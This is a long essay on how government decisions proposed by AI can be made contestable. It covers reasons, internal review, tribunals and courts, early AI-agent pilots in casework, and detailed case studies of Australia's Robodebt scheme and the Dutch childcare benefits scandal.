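# Designing AI-proposed government decisions so that the people affected can contest them

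## How governments decide, give reasons and hear appeals

Public authorities grant or refuse unemployment pay, set the hours of care a disabled person gets, raise debts against people and issue visas. American agencies decide more cases in a year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Many of these decisions are wrong. The paper collects estimates that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect and that the federal workers' compensation system errs in 20 to 40% of cases.

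Governments now let software, including artificial intelligence (AI), do part of this work. An *AI-proposed decision* is a decision on a person's rights or duties that an AI system drafts or recommends and that an official or an automatic rule then puts into effect. The person affected usually has the same right of appeal as when officials made such decisions themselves. The value of that right depends on the decision's *contestability*, the degree to which the person can in practice challenge it and have it corrected. Appeal procedures were developed for decisions made by an official who had read the file and could tell a reviewer what was in it. An ordinary claim decided without AI shows how these procedures work.

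### One claim, from the form to the court

Magesh and colleagues describe how Colorado decides claims for unemployment pay. Suppose a care worker leaves her job and files a claim explaining how and why it ended. The authority notifies her former employer, who may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging that she quit without reason. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, mainly has to determine whether she earned enough in the period that counts and whether she left through no fault of her own. Where the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator puts further questions to one side or both, in an exchange that can take weeks. A claimant may mention only in passing that staffing was short and the workplace unsafe, and the adjudicator has to work out whether that was a general complaint or a legal ground for leaving.

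The adjudicator uses this evidence to make findings of fact, for example that the care home had one person on duty at night and that the worker who left had never complained to the manager. Applying the rule is a separate step, which here means deciding whether a worker who leaves an understaffed home without complaining first leaves through her own fault. An adjudicator can get one step right and the other wrong, and some reviewers are allowed to reopen only one of the two. The authority then sends a notice with the result, the deadline for an appeal and a *statement of reasons*, which sets out the facts it found, the rule it applied and how they led to the result. The *administrative record* consists of the evidence, rules and working material that the adjudicator had.

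If she is refused in Colorado, she can appeal at a hearing before an administrative law judge. In Australia, an appeal against the same refusal would go through more clearly separated stages.

Her first step is *internal review*, in which another official of the same authority reconsiders the decision. This official can take new evidence, notice that somebody misread a payslip and replace the refusal within days, free of charge. But the reviewer works under the same guidance as the first official, often on the same computer system, and cannot rule that the guidance or the system is unlawful.

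The next stage is *merits review*, by a body that can decide the case afresh and substitute its own decision. In Australia that body is the Administrative Review Tribunal, the country's largest administrative tribunal (Kyrou, 2026). It can hear her in person and read an email to the manager that the department never saw. She doesn't have to prove that the official made a mistake, only that a different decision is the right one on the evidence now available. But the tribunal has no more power than the official had, so it cannot waive a condition in the statute because the result is harsh. Its order also settles only her claim. Other people whom the department refused on the same reading of the rules must bring their own appeals, unless the department changes its practice.

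In *judicial review*, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. It checks whether the official had the power to make the decision, heard her side, considered what the statute required and reached a conclusion that some evidence could support. The judge will not normally decide whether the care home was unsafe. If the department made a legal error, the court usually sends the case back, and the department may refuse her again on better grounds. The advantage of judicial review is that the court's reading of the statute also governs later cases.

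If an AI system misreads one payslip, an internal reviewer or a tribunal can correct the mistake, but neither is well placed to stop the system from applying an unlawful rule to everybody.

### Why authorities must give reasons

All of these reviewers start from the statement of reasons, which legislatures in many places require. The American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to give a brief statement of the grounds when they deny a request, and Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 gives applicants a right to ask for reasons.

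The duty to give reasons first affects the official who has to write them. An adjudicator who has to write "she did not complain to her manager" has some cause to check whether anybody asked her. Reasons also help the claimant judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble. She can't do much with "you left voluntarily", but if the decision says "your employer's log contains no complaint", she knows to look for the email she sent. The reviewer needs reasons to test the decision, since a bare refusal does not show whether the official considered safety and rejected the point or never thought of it. Lawyers and philosophers add that giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can follow an argument and reply to it, which matters even when the decision is correct and nobody appeals.

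Reasons written by a person usually serve these purposes together. When a language model writes them, fluent reasons may help the claimant decide whether to appeal without disciplining the official's thinking, because the official did not have to think to produce them.

Courts have long been suspicious of *post hoc reasons*, which are composed after a decision and may not be the reasons it was made. The classic statement is the American Supreme Court's judgment in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, had to approve a utility company's reorganisation. Some of the company's managers had bought preferred shares while the plan was pending. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, relying on principles it believed courts had already laid down for people in positions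 of trust. The Supreme Court found that the precedents did not go that far. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's own experience with reorganisations. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the Court, rejected that defence because a court must judge an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

The Commission then reconsidered and refused again, this time relying on its own experience and the aims of the statute, and it won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The *Chenery* principle therefore allows the same result the second time, but it requires the body to which the legislature gave the decision to have actually made it on the ground offered in its defence. If a court accepted a good reason that no official had considered, the court and the lawyers would in effect be taking the decision themselves. A claimant who had built an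 appeal against one reason would face another. Authorities would also have less need to look for reasons before deciding if they could supply them afterwards.

English courts take a similar approach but allow more clarification. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a homeless family and wrote that it was not satisfied they had suffered the harassment they described. After the father went to court, the responsible officer swore that he had been prepared to accept the harassment and had refused for a different reason. The Court of Appeal overturned the refusal and held that an authority may clarify its original reasons but should not ordinarily replace them with new ones.

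Both cases involved people who could have testified about their reasoning. With an AI-proposed decision, before the letter goes out, a model can write a plausible justification for whichever outcome the official approved. Reasons produced this way are dated on time, but they may still have been written to justify an outcome that was already chosen.

### From calculator to agent

How far this worry applies depends on how much of the work the software does. Some programs only calculate. An official finds the facts, the program multiplies days by a daily rate, and the claimant can redo the sum herself. Systems that flag cases have a larger role. Magesh and colleagues report that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to batch similar claims. A flag does not decide a claim, but it affects which files get a second look, and the people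 concerned may never hear of it.

A system that recommends gives the official a result, such as a risk score, a number of care hours or a refusal. The official can decide differently, although people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as *automation bias*. At the far end of the scale, an *AI agent* carries out a task over several steps and chooses the steps itself. It may query databases, ask for missing documents, read them and draft the decision. The official then sees a case that the agent has assembled. If the agent never looked for the care worker's email, an official who reads only the draft cannot tell that it is missing.

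*Contestability*, a page of Australian guidance for government agencies, tells agencies to notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them. This includes cases in which a system recommended a decision to a human, supplied substantive analysis for it, or automated one component of it with little oversight. A decision can therefore fall under the guidance even if an official approved it.

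AI agents are already used in casework, mostly in pilots. Germany's federal digital ministry (BMDS) launched its Agentic AI Hub on 9 March 2026. The OECD's database of AI policies lists 17 municipalities and ten start-ups in 18 pilot projects, on housing benefit and naturalisation among other tasks. The agents check applications for completeness, request missing documents, analyse them and prepare proposals for official decisions, which is nearly all of an adjudicator's work before signing the decision. BMDS's *Ergebnisbericht Agentic AI Hub* concludes that the first round provided technological proof that agents can help an understaffed administration. That conclusion deserves some discount because the ministry sponsored the pilots, and a tool can relieve staff without making decisions easier to challenge. DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub* describes the results as a future blueprint for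 the whole country.

American examples are lower on the scale. In May 2026 Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) described a tool, built on Anthropic's language model Claude, that answers caseworkers' questions about food-stamp policy and cites the rules it relies on. The caseworker still decides eligibility. In California, Riverside County was developing an agent to help caseworkers enrol residents in benefit programmes, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025). Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reported that social workers in a pilot gave good early feedback on a form-filling assistant from the same two developers, Nava and Amplifi. These assistants help with applications rather than decisions,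 but an error they make on a form becomes evidence in the applicant's file.

The best-measured case comes from Colorado, where Magesh and colleagues worked with the state's labour department on a language-model system that helps adjudicators write questions for claimants and employers. One component reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them, and a second component drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. In a randomised trial on real past claims, the researchers compared the model alone, adjudicators with the model and adjudicators without it. The AI-assisted questions were much better than those in the historical files, and adjudicators rated the system highly. But the AI-assisted questions were no better than those written by unaided adjudicators in the same trial, and took no less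 time to produce. The system may, however, have reduced differences between adjudicators. An agency that compared the AI-assisted questions only with its old files would have credited the AI with an improvement that unaided staff matched in the trial. Although the system only drafts questions and recommends no outcome, those questions matter for appeals because they shape the evidence in the file that a tribunal sees.

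### What it means to contest a decision

People often use three related ideas in place of contestability. *Transparency* is how much outsiders can see of a system, such as whether it exists, what data it uses and how often it makes mistakes. An *explanation* tells one person why she got her result. *Recourse* is what she could change about her situation to get a different result next time. Suppose the department tells the care worker that four more weeks of earnings would have qualified her. That is useful recourse if she really was four weeks short. But if the department lost four of her payslips, she needs a way to show that this decision was wrong, and advice on working longer doesn't help her do that.

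*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which takes the decision to be valid, from contestation, which takes it to be possibly wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains that the two require different information, using the example of a program that filters job applicants. For recourse, a rejected applicant wants to know about things she can control, such as doing one more internship. To contest the decision, she may most need to know that the program would have passed her had she been white. She can use that fact as grounds for her challenge even though she can't change her race, so one explanation will seldom serve both purposes.

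A good explanation is not enough to make a challenge possible. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who hears that her risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision and still be unable to verify the score or produce evidence against it. Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who got at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap is large but unreliable, because the group without access is small and Stewart attributes the pattern mostly to which cases reach litigation. The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which stronger cases tend to allow. The sample may also be missing administrative appeals, the route most benefit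 claimants take.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) gave the fullest early account of what a legal right to contest could look like. American proposals at the time relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban, both law professors, argued for adding an individual right modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They sort possible designs into four archetypes along two axes. The first axis runs from rules to standards. A contestation rule fixes notice, deadlines and form in advance, while a contestation standard establishes that people may contest and leaves the details to whoever runs the process. The second axis runs from procedure to substance, from a bare right to be heard to a right that also specifies the grounds on which a challenge succeeds.

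Two of the laws they study show how much the choice matters. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers American credit card charges, lists what counts as a billing error and sets time limits for the customer's complaint and the company's reply. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to contest certain automated decisions, with hardly any detail on how. A cardholder therefore knows what to write and by when, while someone relying on the GDPR depends much more on national law or the company to supply the procedure. Benefit claimants in most rich countries are already in a position more like the cardholder's, with deadlines, a tribunal and statutory conditions to argue about. AI can leave these protections in place but remove what they depend on, such as an official who knows why the claim failed.

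Kars Alfrink and colleagues, who are design researchers, want people to be able to contest AI systems long before the appeal stage. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes their definition of contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out their approach, which they call contestable AI "by design". The system should have built-in safeguards, controls that let people intervene in its decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools with which outsiders can scrutinise it. The organisation around it should, among other practices, open the choice of data and model to dispute during development, monitor quality after launch and submit to outside oversight. One attraction of this approach is that a dispute over design can remove a bad rule before anyone suffers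 from it, whereas a claimant can challenge a refusal only once it has hurt her. Alfrink and colleagues built the framework from published research, and *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody had yet validated it in practice.

Researchers disagree about what contestability is. Alfrink and colleagues define it as a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the humans who control the system. Huang and Grote define it far more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They want to separate the question of whether an authority should use a model on a whole population, which experts must settle, from the question of whether one decision was wrong, which a layperson must be able to raise. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the error.

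One can test a decision against the narrow definition by reading the refusal letter and asking what the recipient could do with it. But the definition leaves the recipient to detect the mistake, while *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* would put the *burden of proof*, the rule on who must prove a disputed fact and who loses if nobody can, on the operator. Huang and Grote also simplify by assuming full automation. They acknowledge that a human approver complicates matters, since an official may misuse a sound recommendation or correct a bad one, but they set the problem aside. It is central to AI-proposed decisions, because the claimant has to find out both what the system recommended and what the official did with it. Even an informative letter doesn't help her unless someone must answer her objection. A workable account keeps Huang and Grote's focus on the single decision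 and adds Alfrink and colleagues' insistence on people and procedures that respond.

### What an effective appeal needs

Five conditions follow for the care worker, and a failure at any one of them defeats the rest.

To contest a decision, the person affected must first know about it. If an AI system contributed to the decision, she also needs to know that, or she will not think to ask what the system did. The Australian guidance in *Contestability* recommends that the notice of the decision plainly state that AI was involved, what review rights she has and how to use them.

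A person whose claim is denied must understand the reason well enough to answer it. She needs to know which finding led to the denial, in words she can compare with her own papers. A list of every factor a model considered can leave her as unable to respond as if she had been given no reason.

She must be able to afford to object. Many tribunals charge benefit claimants nothing, but she may still need an adviser, time off from a new job and money to live on while she waits. Whether she can afford this depends largely on *suspensive effect*, the rule that an authority does not enforce a decision while an appeal against it is pending. Without this rule, a person who disputes a debt may have to start repaying it before the appeal is decided.

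A person contesting a decision must be able to reach someone with the power to change it. An interface could let people dispute an output within the AI system, but *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) warns that the lack of human contact could make the process seem less fair, and suggests that authorities could instead adapt existing internal reviews and tribunals. Such reviews work only if the reviewer can examine how the system produced its output. Under the Australian guidance, each agency should therefore have a person who can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the AI did.

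A remedy must also come in time. As of 2017, injured American veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on their disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died waiting, according to figures that Magesh and colleagues cite. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) write that British tribunals that hear administrative appeals have record backlogs, and ask whether the use of AI is part of the explanation. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many Australian courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Authorities that draft decisions with agents could add to this workload. If they issue refusals faster, appeals can rise even when the share of wrong decisions stays the same, and the wait grows unless somebody funds more hearings.

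## Robodebt and the debts calculated from averaged income

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing tax data with benefit records. It began as a pilot in April 2015 and ran until November 2019. The government raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people in that time, according to the later public inquiry, cited in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). These people all had the usual Australian rights of review, and by 2017 the merits-review tribunal was ruling against the department that ran the scheme. The department continued to raise debts by the same method for more than two years.

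### From tax record to debt

Centrelink, the payments arm of the Department of Human Services, paid benefits each fortnight, and the amount depended on what the recipient had earned in that fortnight. Recipients declared these earnings during the year, while employers reported pay to the tax office as an annual total with the dates of employment. Robodebt compared the two records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), from a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, gives the fullest account of how it did this. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces long passages from the report.

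The department matched the records by computer and found 866,857 possible overpayments for the tax years 2010–11 to 2012–13. (Later budgets extended the scheme to 2017–18.) It then gave each person the employer's figure and the period of employment, and required them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or could not account for the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period (26 for a full tax year). It did the same if they went online and agreed with the employer's figure, which an honest person might well do, since the total for the year could be correct.

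When the averaged amount was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and the department raised a debt, in many cases with a 10% penalty. People still on benefit had 28 days to agree on repayments before the department began automatically deducting money from their payments. It pursued former recipients through debt collectors and could seize their tax refunds, mostly with automatically generated notices. Some people also faced the threat of an order forbidding them to leave the country.

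The department had matched tax data for years before Robodebt, and officers used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year. They examined the file, talked to the recipient and could use legal powers to get details from the employer. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the result was about right. Robodebt kept the matching and the averaging but removed the investigation between them. It also went back about five years, on the theory that all the unreviewed discrepancies must contain debts. But according to the Commission's report, a discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and officers had probably already found most of the money in the files they had chosen to review.

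### A false debt, worked through

This example uses a simpler benefit rule than the real Australian one. A recipient may earn 150 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A care worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and draws benefit for the other 13. She has no other income during that time and declares this correctly every time. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year.

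| | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she should lose per fortnight | not on benefit | $0 |
| Benefit she should lose, using the average | not on benefit | $425 |
| False debt | none | 13 × $425 = $5,525 |

The averaged 1,000 dollars is 850 above the free amount, and half of 850 is 425. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of 5,525 dollars, which a 10% penalty would raise to 6,077.50, although she owes nothing. More generally, someone with yearly earnings *Y* who had no income during *n* fortnights on benefit gets a false debt of *n* × 0.5 × (*Y*/26 − 150), if the average is above 150 dollars and her benefit was at least as large as the supposed overpayment.

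The employer reported her pay correctly, she declared her income correctly, and the computer divided correctly. The error arises because the system treats money she earned before she claimed benefit as if she had earned it while claiming. The false debt appears only if the employer's form covers the whole year, and she doesn't control what dates the employer reports. If the employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread the 26,000 dollars over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt.

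Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings never vary, and few benefit recipients have such steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Commission, analysed the government's data. He found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income in the Robodebt years, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* recounts. Many had also been on benefit for only part of the year. Students fared badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as he explained in Austaxpolicy. The department also had a warning from the pilot, whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they came from averaging.

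The method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. Entitlement under the Social Security Act 1991 depended on income in each fortnight, so to claim money back the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid someone in a particular fortnight. The average gave an official, at most, a reason to ask questions. Nobody can conclude from a yearly figure that someone was overpaid in a past fortnight, as the lawyer Joel Townsend explained in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

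LSJ stresses that Robodebt contained no AI. Carney thinks it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making, since the department had mainly automated an old process by withdrawing the people who investigated. Anyone who knew that the department had divided a year's pay by 26 could have found the mistake with simple arithmetic, but recipients did not know because the department kept its method secret. Its proposal to the ministers who approved the budget did not explicitly mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". According to Carney, the details remained obscure even to Victoria Legal Aid's solicitors and to Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister in two Federal Court challenges to the scheme. An authority can therefore make a decision impossible to contest by not disclosing the formula behind it, even if the formula is simple.

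### Why the appeals did not stop it

Before Robodebt, officers had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient, although nobody had changed the statute. The care worker would have to show when she earned her pay during a year that might be five years in the past. She has no payslips for the disputed fortnights because she had no employer then. She would need the payslips from the earlier 13 fortnights to show that she earned the whole 26,000 dollars in them. If she had thrown them away, or the care home had closed, she would probably lose. The Commission considered this plainly unreasonable, because the department had given people no reason to expect such a demand when they declared their income. The department had the power to ask the employer but had largely stopped using it.

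Someone who objected anyway faced two rounds inside the department, a reconsideration by the original decision-maker and then an internal review. The statute required only the internal review. The department aims to complete that review within 49 days, but it can badly overrun this target. The department also had a practice of refusing or delaying the formal final decision that a person needs to go to the tribunal. Carney writes that without that decision, people could only keep dealing with the department or give up.

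Debt collection did not always pause during a review. An advocate told a parliamentary inquiry about a client with a brain injury whose Centrelink debt was under review (evidence reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2022). Her record noted that recovery should stop during the review, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. The advocate was first told that the calls were probably a scam. Centrelink then admitted that its computer was making them, that nobody could override it, and that the most Centrelink could do was reduce the amount.

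Carney calculated that one debt in 2,000, or about 400 in all, reached external review at the tribunal. The department had never tagged its Robodebt cases, so staff had to search tribunal debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for one and lost, or how many of those then gave up.

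Some people did reach the tribunal, then called the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and its first-tier members ruled the method unlawful in about 210 cases. In those cases, merits review worked as it should. Carney was one of the members who set debts aside, so he has a stake in this history, but he based his count on files that the Commission's staff compiled.

But the first tier sat in private and did not publish its reasons. A government appeal to the second tier would have led to a public hearing and a published ruling, but the government did not appeal any of the 210 decisions. The Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. By not appealing, the government also avoided publicity about how many such rulings there were. Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews,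 where her reviewers heard objections to the same kind of debt. She admitted to the Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported.

The next recipient's lawyer therefore could not cite an earlier win, and the recipient might not know that anyone had won. The scheme's speed made this worse. Carney puts it at 20,000 new debts a week, which means the department raised another 210 in under half an hour of office time. A Federal Court judge later said the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or appealed them so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes the passage as a warning to agencies.

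The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was one of the few outsiders able to look at the scheme as a whole. The Commission found that the two departments responsible, Human Services and Social Services, misled the office when it investigated in early 2017. Social Services tried to withhold legal advice it had received in 2014 and represented the scheme as lawful. Carney also faults the office for not using all its powers and for leaving its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports.

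### The courts, the settlements and the Royal Commission

Victoria Legal Aid challenged the method in the Federal Court twice in 2019. When Madeleine Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. In Deanna Amato's case, the Commonwealth consented on 27 November 2019 to orders in which Justice Davies declared her debt invalid, because averaged income alone could not support a finding that she owed one. The government had announced earlier that month that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. Carney contrasts this with a 1977 dispute over unemployment pay, which the High Court settled within months.

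He also concludes from *Amato* that judicial review might not stop a future scheme that applied a lawful rule to badly wrong data. A court could end Robodebt because the scheme broke the law. Without that ground, the people affected would have to rely on internal reviews and tribunals, which failed under Robodebt.

After *Amato* the government decided to cancel every debt that involved averaging. This meant repaying or writing off 1.751 billion dollars in total, including refunds of 746 million to about 381,000 people. In November 2020 the government settled a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, for 112 million dollars on the day the trial was due to start. The claimants later appealed, arguing that this was too little. In September 2025 the government agreed to a further settlement costing 548.5 million, of which 475 million is compensation and most of the rest pays for administration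 and legal costs. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, more than eleven years after the pilot began. Carney puts the total cost at 2.4 billion dollars.

The Royal Commission reported on 7 July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. She described senior managers who measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. The minister's 2016 briefings did not mention staff complaints about wrong debts. The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. Some of these deaths may have led to an internal review of the individual case, but none prompted the departments to examine the scheme.

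### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, as saying that the Robodebt report's key message was basically that "There should have been a human in the loop". The history before 2015 partly supports his view. An officer who telephoned the care home would have learned when the care worker left, and the debt would have disappeared. Requiring an investigation in each case would also have kept the number of debts far below 20,000 a week, because investigations take time.

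Assigning an investigator to every discrepancy would have recreated the old system on a larger budget and defeated Robodebt's purpose. The Commission found that the predicted savings depended on doing most of the work online, with as little staff involvement as possible.

Weaker kinds of human involvement did not prevent the harm. Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists a "manual intervention" phase among the scheme's successive names, and compliance officers worked on cases throughout. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist about systematic errors in the debts. According to a summary of the worker's account, staff were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing about it, but the reply did not address the incorrect debts. The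 department later introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the complaints were valid.

Requiring an official to approve every averaged debt would not have made the debts lawful. The official would have seen the yearly total, the dates and the averaged income on her screen, and she could have confirmed that the division was correct. But the law required her to decide whether Centrelink had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight, and she could not have worked that out from those figures. Automation bias might have made her less careful, but she would have lacked the information she needed even if she had been fully attentive.

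An official could have prevented the harm if she had been able to obtain payslips or call the employer, had time to do it, and had the authority to drop the debt when the evidence was insufficient. Somebody would also have had to tell her what the Act required, so that she knew the evidence could be insufficient. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre that made a joint submission to the Commission, argued that recipients had no effective access to human arbiters because there was no functional appeals process. The 210 tribunal rulings qualify that account, since some people did reach a human who had all the necessary powers. Those decision-makers corrected individual debts but could not stop the department from producing more.

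### Recommendation 17.1 and what became of it

The Commission's main proposal on automation, recommendation 17.1, was that the government "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in its services. Where an agency automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review. The agency's website should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The recommendation does not require a human decision-maker. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

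Under the disclosure rules, a web page stating that Centrelink divided yearly pay by the number of fortnights would have shown the care worker what was wrong with her debt. It would also have allowed Whiteford or any other outside expert to test the method against the income data years earlier. A right to review would have added less, because recipients already had one. To address the weaknesses in that right, the Commission separately recommended that Services Australia pause recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows otherwise, and that the tribunal publish first-tier rulings with significant legal conclusions.

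In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* of November 2023, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. It rejected an unnumbered recommendation to repeal the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Carney warns that the workings of a future scheme could therefore stay hidden in cabinet papers.

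The largest reform was a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024 and can publish anonymised first-tier decisions and refer recurring problems to ministers. It finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months, and by the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions from its two tiers. The power to publish partly addresses the secrecy that hid the 210 rulings, but the tribunal chooses whether to use it, and the second tier no longer hears social security cases in public. Carney thinks individuals again have an adequate way to correct their own cases, but he is much less confident that these corrections would stop a faulty system, because so few people appeal.

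Recommendation 17.1 has moved more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department consulted from November 2024 to January 2025, speaking to 46 interested parties and receiving more than 40 submissions (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). It published a summary in August 2025. Carney criticises the department's consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement, and for asking how to balance transparency against the protection of sensitive information. He thinks the Commission meant transparency to be unqualified. The recommendation's wording supports him on the safeguards, which have no exceptions. But it only asked the government to "consider" legislation, and holding a consultation is one way to do that.

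In May 2026 Brennan, Sacher and Santow, in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, complained of silence since the consultation. They overlooked the August summary, but they were right that the government had proposed no framework. They also wrote that, as of 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions allowing a computer to make administrative decisions, many without any safeguards. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. According to the same article, the federal information commissioner's office checked 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. Those four did not explain clearly how they did it.

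Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026 to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) noted at the time that the government had still not committed to safeguards. The bill would require risk assessments and explanations to the people affected, and would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian bills. OPAX lists no vote on the bill.

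By early December 2026, more than three years after the Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions. Narrower amendments to the Privacy Act, effective from 10 December 2026, require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make or substantially assist significant decisions using personal data. Carney notes that this may reveal that a system exists but not how it works. Automation has continued, including in care assessments and penalties for jobseekers. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the government confirmed in October it would resume some of those penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy.

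## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For about a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded back whole years of childcare allowance from parents who had made small mistakes in their paperwork, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of the parliamentary inquiry he had chaired, described a working mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, who was told by letter to repay 125,000 euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court mostly agreed with the tax authority, so parents could appeal all the way to it and still lose. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a tribunal repeatedly ruled against the department, which ignored the rulings.

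The allowance dates from 2005 and pays part of the cost of childcare, with a larger share for parents on lower incomes. About 583,000 households received it when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated. The tax authority's allowances office pays in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, when parents have usually spent the money on childcare. The poorest parents get the largest allowances, so they faced the largest repayment demands.

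The self-learning model that the allowances office used did not calculate debts or issue decisions, although people often call this an algorithm scandal. This section draws mostly on *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a Tweede Kamer (Dutch lower house) committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. The report describes several practices that harmed parents in different ways.

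### The risk model, the group investigations and the fraud label

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare allowances using false addresses. The allowances office responded by checking more applications before it paid. It selected them using a "risk classification model", which was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to flag new ones that looked incorrect. Staff then checked the flagged applications by hand and could demand more evidence.

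From March 2016 to October 2018, by the latest count, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for unlawful processing that included this indicator. The office also kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file until June 2020.

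The model's direct effect was that some parents faced more scrutiny than others and were paid later. A parent with complete papers could pass the check, but she could not appeal against being selected for it. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* adds that the official doing the check received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The official therefore could not have told her why she was selected. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection rules.

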